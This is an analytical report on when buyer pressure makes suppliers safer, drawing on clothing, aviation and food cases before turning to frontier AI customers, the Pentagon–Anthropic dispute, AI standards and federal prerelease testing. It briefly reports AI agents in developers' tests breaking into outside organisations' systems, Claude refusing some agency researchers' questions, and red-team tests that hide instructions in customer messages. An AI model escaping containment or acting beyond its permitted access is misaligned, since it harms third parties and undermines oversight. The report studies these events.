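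**Someone can inspect the danger.** Airlines paid for better terrain warnings before the law required them, but none objected to the flawed MCAS software on the 737 MAX. An airline can see whether a warning device is in the cockpit, but only Boeing knew how much control MCAS had. Alexander (2019) makes a related distinction for clothing, where a brand can choose and approve a shirt's physical features but needs trust or monitoring to influence how a factory makes it.

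A $2,000 inspection could have revealed the danger at Rana Plaza, but nobody paid for one. Buyers can also mistake a check of paperwork for an inspection. The car makers, for example, could verify that a plant had its certificate without learning anything about its emissions.

### Conditions that help

**Buyers are few or act together.** Joint action matters when each customer buys only a small part of what a supplier sells. Mayer and Gereffi cite research finding that a single brand accounts for only a small share of most clothing factories' business, which weakens its threats. Peanut Corporation of America sold to others when Nestlé refused to buy from it. Joint action isn't always necessary, since Jack in the Box and Gap each changed their suppliers' behaviour without help from other buyers.

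Agreement among buyers achieves little unless they also change what they buy. Star-Kist's two main competitors quickly copied its dolphin-safe policy, and the three companies together sold 84% of the canned tuna in the United States, so fishing crews had few other buyers. Large coffee companies agreed on a common standard for growers but bought only about a fifth of the coffee that met it, so growers who had paid to comply had good reason to doubt that it was worth the expense.

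**Buyer pressure worked better when buyers could replace the supplier.** Delta could suspend its code-share agreement with Korean Air after a crash and keep selling other flights. Alaska Airlines would have had to wait years for aircraft from another manufacturer if it had stopped buying from Boeing. Gap's suppliers improved more when they faced more competitors in their product category.

The car study seems to show the opposite, because plants were less likely to certify when many other firms made the same parts. I think the difference lies in whether the buyer acted on its threat.

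Buyers can easily drop a supplier that has many competitors, but that supplier can often find other customers. Gap dropped failing factories, while the car makers mostly kept uncertified plants as suppliers.

A buyer doesn't need to be able to replace the supplier when the demand takes little work to meet. The government had no easy substitute for either Windows or GCC High. Microsoft provided the settings the Air Force wanted, which Windows already had, but FedRAMP's reviewers never got the detailed diagrams they asked for.

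Having few buyers and many possible suppliers matters mainly because it makes refusing a buyer's demands expensive for a supplier. A buyer that can do without the supplier can threaten to leave, and the supplier would lose revenue if it couldn't sell elsewhere.

**The inspection is independent and shared.** Independence probably matters more than sharing. Nestlé's own inspectors turned down the Georgia peanut plant. Six years later, an auditor chosen and paid by the supplier rated it "superior". The plant could have improved by then, but the later outbreak makes that hard to believe. The Gujarat trial also suggests that independence matters.

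An inspector who works for the buyer can be independent enough. Gap's own staff carried out most of its audits, but a computer calculated the score after the auditor had left, and factory managers could not lobby to change it. Jack in the Box relied on testing by its supplier, but Jack in the Box had helped design the tests, and the supplier's contract depended on them.

Sharing makes inspection cheaper and a bad report more damaging, but it also spreads the mistakes of a poor assessment.

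The seven conditions leave out the supplier's own ability to comply. In her trial of safety committees in Bangladesh, Boudreau (2021) found that poorly managed factories did not improve and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Delmas and Toffel studied nearly 500 American plants and found that companies respond more to outsiders who deal with their influential departments. A firm with a powerful marketing department, for example, is more likely to do what its customers want. Suppliers under the same pressure can therefore respond differently.

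### Why the effect of law is hard to separate

Suppliers may accept a check without legal backing, and legal backing does not guarantee that the check is useful. SOC 2 reports became common without a legal requirement. The Accord succeeded with legal backing, but the approval of GCC High was a failure despite it, and many defence contractors fell short of the security rules in their contracts when they could assess themselves.

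Law can still make customer pressure stronger. In the car study, the car makers made the same demand of every plant, but plants in Mexico were less likely to certify than those in the United States, and plants in Canada were more likely to. Delmas and Montiel suggest that Mexico's lower rate is due to its weaker environmental regulation. Plants that had to publish their emissions also certified at a high rate, which suggests that disclosure rules give suppliers another reason to respond.

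The cases don't show how much legal obligations add to buyer pressure, because those obligations usually came with other incentives or enforcement methods. The US military was legally required to inspect charter airlines, but it was also a large customer with its own soldiers on board. In Bangladesh, the Accord combined a binding contract with shared inspections and a threat to exclude factories, both of which the rival Alliance also used.

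Law can also weaken buyer pressure. Competition rules discourage buyers from jointly refusing a supplier, and the Ontario ruling on Rana Plaza gave auditors a reason to promise less.

### Accidents, regulation and new technology

Most of these schemes began after a disaster. An accident can make customers more demanding, but it can also frighten suppliers into changing on their own and lead governments to pass new laws. If safety then improves, all three may have contributed.

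After a major disaster, an industry's safety record would probably improve for a while even if nobody changed anything. Suppose an industry has a 10% chance of a major disaster each year, whatever its customers do. A scheme that starts just after one disaster still has a 59% chance of going five years without another. Its founders could easily mistake this for success, which is one reason the absence of a second Rana Plaza is weak evidence that the Accord worked.

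The history of the Accord suggests that accidents matter because they change what buyers are willing to do. Before the Rana Plaza collapse, a similar agreement never attracted enough buyers to take effect. Afterwards, dozens signed within weeks. Gap's managers told Amengual and Distelhorst that the disaster, together with a change of leadership, led the company to add penalties. But the disaster can't explain the difference between factories just above and just below the cut-off, because all of them were exposed to the same events.

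New regulations are harder to rule out as a cause of the improvements, because for both hamburgers and tankers they came at about the same time as the buyers' demands. Buyers may also act early because they expect a law, as the airlines that fitted terrain warnings perhaps did. In that case, the buyers affected when the improvement happened more than how large it eventually was.

Technology can reduce harm even if suppliers are no more careful, as double hulls did for oil spills. But buyers sometimes help new technology succeed. Airlines that bought terrain warning systems before the deadline gave the manufacturer sales and experience, and Jack in the Box gave its supplier a reason to develop better testing. Treating technology as completely separate from buyer pressure would understate the buyers' role in those cases.

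The best way to deal with these explanations is to compare similar suppliers at the same time. Studies of Gap's factories, the polluting plants in Gujarat and the safety committees in Bangladesh did this, and all three found that better checks or enforcement changed behaviour, although the Gujarat audits went to a regulator rather than a buyer. They measured common problems such as blocked exits or excessive smoke. No comparable study exists for rare disasters, so the case that buyers can prevent them depends on whether fixing everyday faults also makes disasters less likely. That link is plausible for a locked fire exit but less so for a software flaw that nobody knows about.

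### The bias towards famous cases

Writers on this subject tend to study schemes that are already well known. *The New Self-Governance* draws its theory from six of the best-studied examples, covering coffee, tuna, fisheries, timber, food and artificial DNA. Failed attempts are harder to study, because a customer that asks for a safer product, gets no reply and buys the product anyway leaves little evidence.

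Studying only successes can make an unimportant condition look important. Suppose buyers make 100 attempts and 10 succeed. Researchers study eight of the successes and find that seven involved a few large buyers. If 70 of the 90 failures also involved a few large buyers, the condition would be nearly as common among the failures and would explain very little about why some attempts succeeded.

Some failures come to light through disasters, such as Rana Plaza and the peanut outbreak, but these are the worst failures, not typical ones. The car study is valuable because it started from a directory of about 80% of North American car suppliers and counted the plants that missed the deadline, which made up 73% of its sample. Gap's records are similarly complete for one company, although a retailer that lets researchers examine its audits may take audits more seriously than most.

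Hindsight also affects the ratings, because knowing whether a scheme worked influences how credible its threats seem. A fairer test would rate the conditions before the outcome is known. Fifteen cases are also too few for a statistical test, since seven conditions with only two possible ratings each can combine in 128 ways. The evidence is strongest for the cost of refusal, because Gap changed its policy on that condition while keeping most of the rest of its programme the same.

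## Who buys frontier AI, and how much can they demand?

Businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue and a growing share of OpenAI's. These customers can usually leave at short notice, but demand is rising so fast that losing a typical one would barely affect a developer. The largest customers and the cloud companies that resell the models have more bargaining power. The Pentagon pressed harder than any other buyer in 2026, when it wanted Anthropic to drop restrictions on how the military could use its models.

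### The main sellers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell most of the frontier AI that businesses buy. The best-known estimate of their shares comes from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. After surveying 495 American business decision-makers in late 2025, Menlo put Anthropic at 40% of business spending on language models, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. But Menlo has invested in Anthropic, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes, so it gains if people believe Anthropic is ahead. The estimate is also old, since Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly four times its revenue for the whole of 2025.

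Company accounts are a better source. Anthropic published detailed accounts for the first time on 26 October 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing. They imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's revenue that quarter was about $5.7 billion, according to Augment Pulse, a newsletter whose publisher holds a position in Anthropic.

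But the two companies count revenue differently. When a customer buys a dollar's worth of AI through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole dollar, while OpenAI counts only its own share of about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic's payments to cloud companies and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Subtracting that amount would lower its revenue for the period by about a sixth. Both companies' totals include subscriptions sold to individuals as well as business spending.

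### Where the revenue comes from

Businesses that pay by usage provided about 80% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in first-half revenue, Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. OpenAI depends more on consumers. It said in early 2026 that businesses provided about 40% of its revenue and that it expected their share to reach half by the end of the year.

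Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud company rather than directly from the developer. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can add Anthropic's Claude models to their existing cloud accounts, and the cloud company bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

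Government contracts are small by comparison. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other American developers. If Anthropic had received the full $200 million in the first half of 2026, that would have been about 1% of the company's revenue.

Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. None exceeded 10%, while the two largest in 2025 each accounted for 12%, so the company has become somewhat less dependent on any one buyer. Anthropic has not named the customers.

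Below the top five, about 250 customers spent at least $10 million in the year to September 2026, and more than 11,900 spent at least $100,000. Sacra, a research firm, attributes 74% of Anthropic's revenue over twelve months to large customers and the rest to about 40 million smaller ones.

### What customers can threaten

Most of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic cannot cut its own costs as easily. By the end of September it had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Kahn points out that it owes much of this money however little its customers use. If it lost a tenth of its revenue, it would still owe most of the money.

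Switching models is technically fairly easy for a customer that prepares for it. Cloud marketplaces offer several developers' models through one account, and a company that has tested two models on its own work can move tasks between them when the price or quality changes.

In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted them 18 days later, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The government had told Anthropic to block foreign nationals, and the company could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. Jan Karstens, an executive at the software company Avantra, says in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that teams which had planned for losing a model "barely noticed", while others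 had to scramble. This is his impression, and he doesn't say how many teams had prepared.

Customers move to new models quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Many of these customers are probably upgrading from one Claude model to the next, which puts much less pressure on Anthropic than losing them to a competitor would. When Menlo surveyed companies in mid-2025, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier over the previous year and only 11% had switched suppliers.

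Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after more than doubling in the second. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals' and partly to its terms for keeping data from customers who use Fable. If he is right, some customers bought less because of a contract term, though that term concerned their own data and not the safety of outsiders.

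Large banks may have a different kind of leverage, because they hold records of skilled work that developers would like to train on. Developers' standard business terms normally rule out training on a customer's data. OpenAI has instead paid former investment bankers to produce examples of financial modelling. A bank that offered its own examples, or helped a developer test a model on real tasks, could ask for the results of safety tests in return. Client confidentiality would limit what it could offer.

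### What weakens the threat

If customers who provide 5% of Anthropic's revenue all left over a safety dispute, Anthropic would replace the lost revenue in less than two weeks at the third quarter's rate of growth. For every $100 that existing customers spent a year earlier, they now spend about $900, even after subtracting those who left or cut back, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

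Computing power is also scarce. When a developer can't serve everyone who wants its models, it can give a departing customer's capacity to someone else. Anthropic warns investors that it may not get enough computing power to serve its customers adequately.

This advantage may not last. Anthropic expects its growth to slow, but it will still have to make its payments for computing. If supply catches up with demand, a developer with hundreds of billions of dollars of fixed commitments will have a strong reason to keep its customers happy.

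Some customers would find it hard to leave. The software company Zapier polled 500 American executives, and 47% said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut down the next day. Zapier sells tools that connect businesses to many AI models, so it benefits when companies worry about relying on one. Executives may also overstate the disruption.

A customer's bargaining power also depends on how much it spends. A customer that spends $100,000 a year provides about 0.0003% of Anthropic's revenue and will normally have to accept the standard terms. The few hundred customers that spend more than $10 million are better placed to negotiate.

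Anthropic is encouraging its business customers to sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend in exchange for lower prices. By June 2026 customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, slightly less than Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter. A customer that signs such a contract gives up much of its freedom to leave, so it has the most leverage just before it signs. At that point it could ask for an outside audit as well as a discount.

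The three cloud companies are in the strongest position, because they could refuse to list a model on their marketplaces until its developer met a safety requirement. But they have mixed interests. Anthropic's prospectus describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Amazon owns roughly 9% of the company, and both Amazon and Google collect fees when Claude sells and payments when Anthropic rents their computers. A strict requirement that slowed Claude's sales would cost them money, but it could also help their own models, so Anthropic might reasonably suspect their motives.

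Cloud sales may also make it harder for ordinary buyers to put pressure on the developer, since they deal mainly with the cloud company. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* raises the possibility that Claude will increasingly come built into other software, whether or not the customer chose it.

### What the Pentagon asked for

In both the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and Southwest's contract for the 737 MAX, a large customer pushed its supplier towards less caution. Anthropic says that in 2024 it became the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. The military and intelligence agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations.

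During contract talks in the winter of 2025–26, the Pentagon asked for "unfettered access to Claude across all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to give up two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, and the talks collapsed.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would have the company designated a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He signed the formal decision on 3 March, relying on two laws. Unlike cancelling a contract, the designation let the Pentagon stop its other suppliers from using Claude in their work for the military.

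### Each side's reasons

Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and could endanger soldiers and civilians. It also considered mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. It did not think limiting the military to lawful uses was enough, because the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those records on a large scale.

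The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. It also feared that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. According to the law firm Steptoe's account of the case, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use.

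The Pentagon and Anthropic describe the restrictions differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He asked who was in the military's supply chain "besides weapons developers". Anthropic has described its objections as two narrow exceptions. If Michael is right, the military had a much stronger practical reason to look for another supplier than Anthropic's account suggests.

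The Pentagon has a strong case for choosing another supplier, since any customer can reject a seller's terms. It has a weaker case for keeping Claude out of other companies' military work. That restriction would make sense if a subcontractor's copy of Claude could fail during an operation, but it makes less sense for a subcontractor that uses Claude to draft routine documents.

Anthropic's structure may have made refusal easier. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI, alongside shareholders' profits. The contract was also a small part of its business.

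### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in California and Washington because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the designation under a military purchasing law was "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's public criticism (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of the company. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her order also blocked the instruction to federal agencies to cut ties with the company, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

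On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which Hegseth had made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The court found "ample support" for his view that Claude posed a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It held that the law did not require hostile intent on Anthropic's part, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

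The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Every supplier that trains and updates a model has that ability. The court also relied on Claude's refusals and on Anthropic's stated objections to particular uses, so its reasoning may not apply to a supplier that has raised no objections. But it gives other developers a reason not to voice theirs.

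Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. A group of 17 former national security officials supported it, arguing that Hegseth announced his decision first and found his reasons afterwards. A think tank aligned with Trump sided with the government, pointing to Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has overturned similar rulings in favour of the executive three times since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

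For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain. Michael says the military does not use it for "war activities" or supply-chain work. The military had found Claude hard to give up at once, and still used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In May Michael also called Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, a separate national security matter for the whole government.

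### How rivals and private customers responded

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work. OpenAI said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the company accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", and critics argued that the contract's limits mostly repeated existing law. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies, but not Anthropic, on its classified systems.

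The Pentagon therefore had replacements in about two months, so any developer that insisted on stricter limits could expect a competitor to take the contract. The former officials warned in their brief that no company could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They were arguing for one side, but the warning is plausible. The rivals' agreements don't prove it, because those companies might have accepted the Pentagon's terms without the threat of a designation.

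Other customers reacted in opposite ways. Harris and Cho describe caution among military contractors and a surge in public use of Claude. In the days after the order, Claude reached the top of Apple's US free app chart. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on the day after OpenAI's announcement as on the day before. Consumers can clearly react quickly to a developer's conduct, but one day's deletions are weak evidence of how many stayed away, and their concern was military use rather than the risk of a catastrophic accident.

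Microsoft, Google and Amazon kept selling Claude to customers outside military work. Contractors have more to lose, because using Claude on a military project could now breach their contracts. Anthropic, which was suing at the time, estimated that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul based on Reuters and Al Jazeera. It also warns investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports. But so far Anthropic has been able to afford to refuse the Pentagon. Its quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $17 billion between the first and third quarters, and it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November.

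There is much less evidence that businesses choose AI suppliers for their safety. Forrester says that some organisations have cut back on Claude because of its cost. Anthropic's prospectus discloses security failures involving four of its models. Some customers may have left over such failures, but this would be hard to see in Anthropic's total revenue because the customers who stayed were spending so much more.

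## What safety requirements do AI buyers impose now?

Most requirements that customers set for AI developers today protect the customers themselves. Businesses ask how a product will handle their data and whether it will do the job they bought it for. The US government also wants to test some models for hacking ability before release, but developers take part voluntarily. Buyers have set almost no public conditions on internal use, meaning a developer's training, testing and running of its own models inside the company. The main new check on internal use is a plan, offered by the developers themselves, to place outside evaluators inside their companies.

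### What private customers check

Companies that buy access to Claude or ChatGPT usually start by asking for much the same assurances they want from any software supplier. These include a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and a promise that the developer won't train on their data. Two newer schemes deal with AI specifically.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. It works much like ISO/IEC 27001, but it has its own 38 reference controls and requires companies to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society. The auditor checks that the company follows its own procedures. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for some of their AI cloud services.

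Suppose a developer's procedures require a committee to review each new model's hacking ability before staff can use it. The auditor can ask to see the committee's records. But the standard doesn't define how much hacking ability is too dangerous, so a developer whose committee approves every model could still pass. The certificate also doesn't cover internal use unless the developer chose to include it. ISO 14001 left car suppliers with similar freedom over pollution.

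AIUC-1 is a narrower and more practical standard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as issuing refunds, as well as answering questions. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Testers attack the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a customer's message, to see whether it leaks data or does something it shouldn't. They must repeat the tests at least every three months.

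Early holders of the certificate include ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, and UiPath, which automates office work, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The standard addresses misuse by others, including precautions against people who would use an agent for cyberattacks or to help make weapons. But the certificate covers the agent and gives very little information about how a frontier developer trained the underlying model. The link to insurance gives the start-up a reason to make the tests demanding, because insurers will stop trusting its certificates if certified agents keep failing. But the start-up also earns more when more companies pass.

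### The bank regulator's framework

On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework for examining how banks use AI. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a presidential order in September required of federal agencies. The framework fills a gap in guidance that the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued in April. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the April guidance left out generative and agentic AI because the technology was new and changing quickly.

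The OCC bases the strength of a bank's controls more on the harm a failure could do than on how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers. The lowest covers tools that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. The highest covers systems that act with significant autonomy and could affect customers or money.

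The OCC's framework describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider, and it creates no new requirements. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the OCC tells examiners that banks are not expected to assess themselves against it. The framework is also about the bank's own use of AI, so an examiner who follows it would look at what a bank's payment agent can do but would have no reason to look at how OpenAI tests its next model.

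Bank supervision could still affect AI developers through their contracts. A bank that knows what examiners may ask will want the answers ready, and only the supplier has some of the answers about a model the bank buys. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) warns AI suppliers that their contracts may be measured against what banks need to show examiners. The law firm suggests writing an agent's limits into the contract. For example, a customer service agent might be allowed to answer questions about accounts and book appointments, but never to waive a fee or accept liability for a claim. For riskier uses, the supplier might pay compensation only for serious breaches but report every action outside the agent's authority.

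Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC thinks testing a system once may not be enough if a supplier can change how it behaves. A bank that took this seriously might also demand notice before a developer replaced a model, and time to test the new one. That would constrain a developer like Anthropic, which gets most of its revenue from models no more than six months old.

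These predictions come from law firms that sell advice on such contracts. The framework is also too new to know how banks will use it. JPMorganChase already sets minimum security controls for its suppliers, so the largest banks could at least add new conditions to existing supplier requirements.

Even if banks adopt every suggestion, their demands would probably cover only harm connected to banking. Mayer Brown reads the framework as concerned with harm to customers, counterparties, markets, critical operations and the bank itself. That list would not include a stranger's attack on a hospital with a model's help, or an accident inside the developer.

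### Federal testing before release

The US government has tried to address misuse by others more directly. By spring 2026 some models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, could find and exploit serious software flaws with little human help. On 2 June President Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine such models before release.

Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* describes how this is meant to work. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and other agencies develop a classified test of a model's hacking ability. The NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so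 that companies running critical infrastructure can fix weaknesses early.

The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, and the White House cancelled a signing ceremony after technology leaders objected. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department, was already doing some of this work without an order, testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under agreements that began in 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined by May 2026, and the office had completed more than 40 assessments.

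The order doesn't cover most internal use. A developer might run a model internally for months, with access to the company's code and computers, before the 30 days begin. The government would then learn about the model's capabilities, but not necessarily about anything it did during those months.

### How purchasing could make the tests compulsory

The government acts here as a security agency, not as a customer. Tillipman argues that it can still make the voluntary tests a condition of sale, because the developers want its business, and she describes three ways this could happen.

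1. **Congress writes the condition into purchasing law.** Her model is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers had to document that their products complied. Other customers began asking for the same documents, and suppliers found it cheaper to make one accessible product than two versions.
2. **The president's officials write it into purchasing rules.** The White House budget office can instruct agencies, which then add clauses to their contracts. This has already happened with a different AI policy. After an order against "woke AI", the Department of Energy made compliance with the administration's "unbiased AI" principles material to winning contracts and being paid. Its clause also binds subcontractors at every level.
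3. **Individual agencies ask for it informally.** An agency can give a bidder a better score for taking part in the tests, or treat participation as a sign that the supplier is reliable. A main contractor can demand it from the companies whose models it uses.

Tillipman thinks an agency's informal preference can at first be more powerful than a formal rule, because suppliers adjust before anyone announces a requirement. If two bidders are otherwise equal and the one that took part in the tests wins, the loser will probably take part next time. The agency can later make participation compulsory with little resistance. FedRAMP and CMMC both became requirements in roughly this way.

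The demand could also reach a developer that never signs a federal contract. Suppose a consulting firm uses Claude to do work for an agency. The firm has to certify that it meets the agency's conditions and could be sued if it certifies falsely, so it will want matching promises from Anthropic.

Tillipman's argument is persuasive about how federal purchasing works, but it is weakened by the claim that the government is the largest buyer, which is true of the economy generally but not of frontier AI. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was a very small part of its revenue, and a developer could give up a contract of that size. The government's other powers probably frighten developers more than losing a contract does, and the Pentagon dispute gave them a recent example.

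Other buyers would also learn less from the tests than from a security certificate. The "covered" label marks a model as dangerous enough to need special handling, so it isn't an approval. The threshold is secret, and Tillipman worries that a developer could lose business because of the label with no effective way to challenge it. She accepts that the test questions must stay secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. She would have the civilian office publish the method and accredit outside testers, with the NSA contributing classified information separately.

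### What has happened since August

The White House finished its framework for testing AI models in early August and arranged a meeting with companies to discuss it, according to an official who gave no further details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

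By late November there was no public sign that the government had made the tests a condition of sale. A law or formal purchasing rule would be public, so the government has almost certainly not adopted either yet. Informal preferences are harder to rule out, because an agency could favour a bidder that took part in the tests, particularly in a classified contract, and neither side would have much reason to disclose it.

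Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* predicted that the framework's force would depend on whether Congress linked it to purchasing or export rules. Tillipman thinks agencies can do most of what is needed without Congress. The Department of Energy's clause supports her view because it turned a president's AI policy into a contract term without a new law.

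Private buyers have shown little interest in prerelease tests of frontier models so far. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* told corporate technology managers that the main issue was how the review might delay new models, not whether developers took part. Customers waiting for a better model may well see testing as a nuisance, as airlines waiting for aircraft sometimes see factory checks.

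### What customers did after the 2026 incidents

In July and August 2026, several developers disclosed that AI agents had reached external systems during tests, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computers. This gave customers a reason to ask how developers contained their models.

The published advice to customers was mostly about managing the agents they already used. For *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, Alspach (2026) interviewed executives at security and consulting firms. They told businesses not to rely on the developers' safeguards, and to find out which agents they were running, what data each could reach and who was responsible for it. One executive said many of her clients had no reliable list of their agents. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) gave similar advice about limiting what an agent may do and stopping it quickly. An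 agent that makes a wrong decision can do more damage by acting on it again.

Banks received a similar message. In *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks*, Crosman (2026) presented the incidents as a warning to stay vigilant while adopting the technology. In *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, McKenzie (2026) came closer to asking for pressure on suppliers, arguing that banks have become accountable for systems they did not design and need to ask their vendors hard questions. But her concern was how the systems make decisions for the bank, which is still a question about the product.

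There is no public case of a large customer making its business conditional on changes to a developer's internal testing. A bank or cloud company could have raised the matter privately, so the absence of a public case doesn't show that no buyer has done this. Still, a coordinated demand like the one clothing brands made after Rana Plaza would have been hard to keep quiet. The people Alspach interviewed also sell help with controlling agents, so they had a reason to recommend it.

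Customers had sensible reasons to look after themselves first. The incidents happened under test conditions that most businesses will never create, and in some tests the developers had deliberately reduced the safeguards. OpenAI found that its agents were more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems when they ran with the normal ChatGPT setup, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI was judging its own product, but if the figure is even roughly right, ordinary customers faced little danger of this kind. The organisations whose systems the agents entered had a stronger complaint, but they may not have been the developer's customers.

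### Evaluators inside the developers

On 12 September, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay calling on developers to slow down, and promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators similar access. Reports of these promises don't mention customer demands.

On 18 September, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They are meant to watch models during training, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and releases them, and talk to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

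This would go further into internal use than any certificate or test customers now ask for. An outside tester can measure what a finished model does but can't see whether managers ignored a warning during training, as an evaluator on site might. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has suggested a simpler remedy: companies shouldn't release products they aren't confident about. That would not have prevented the summer's incidents, because they happened during testing.

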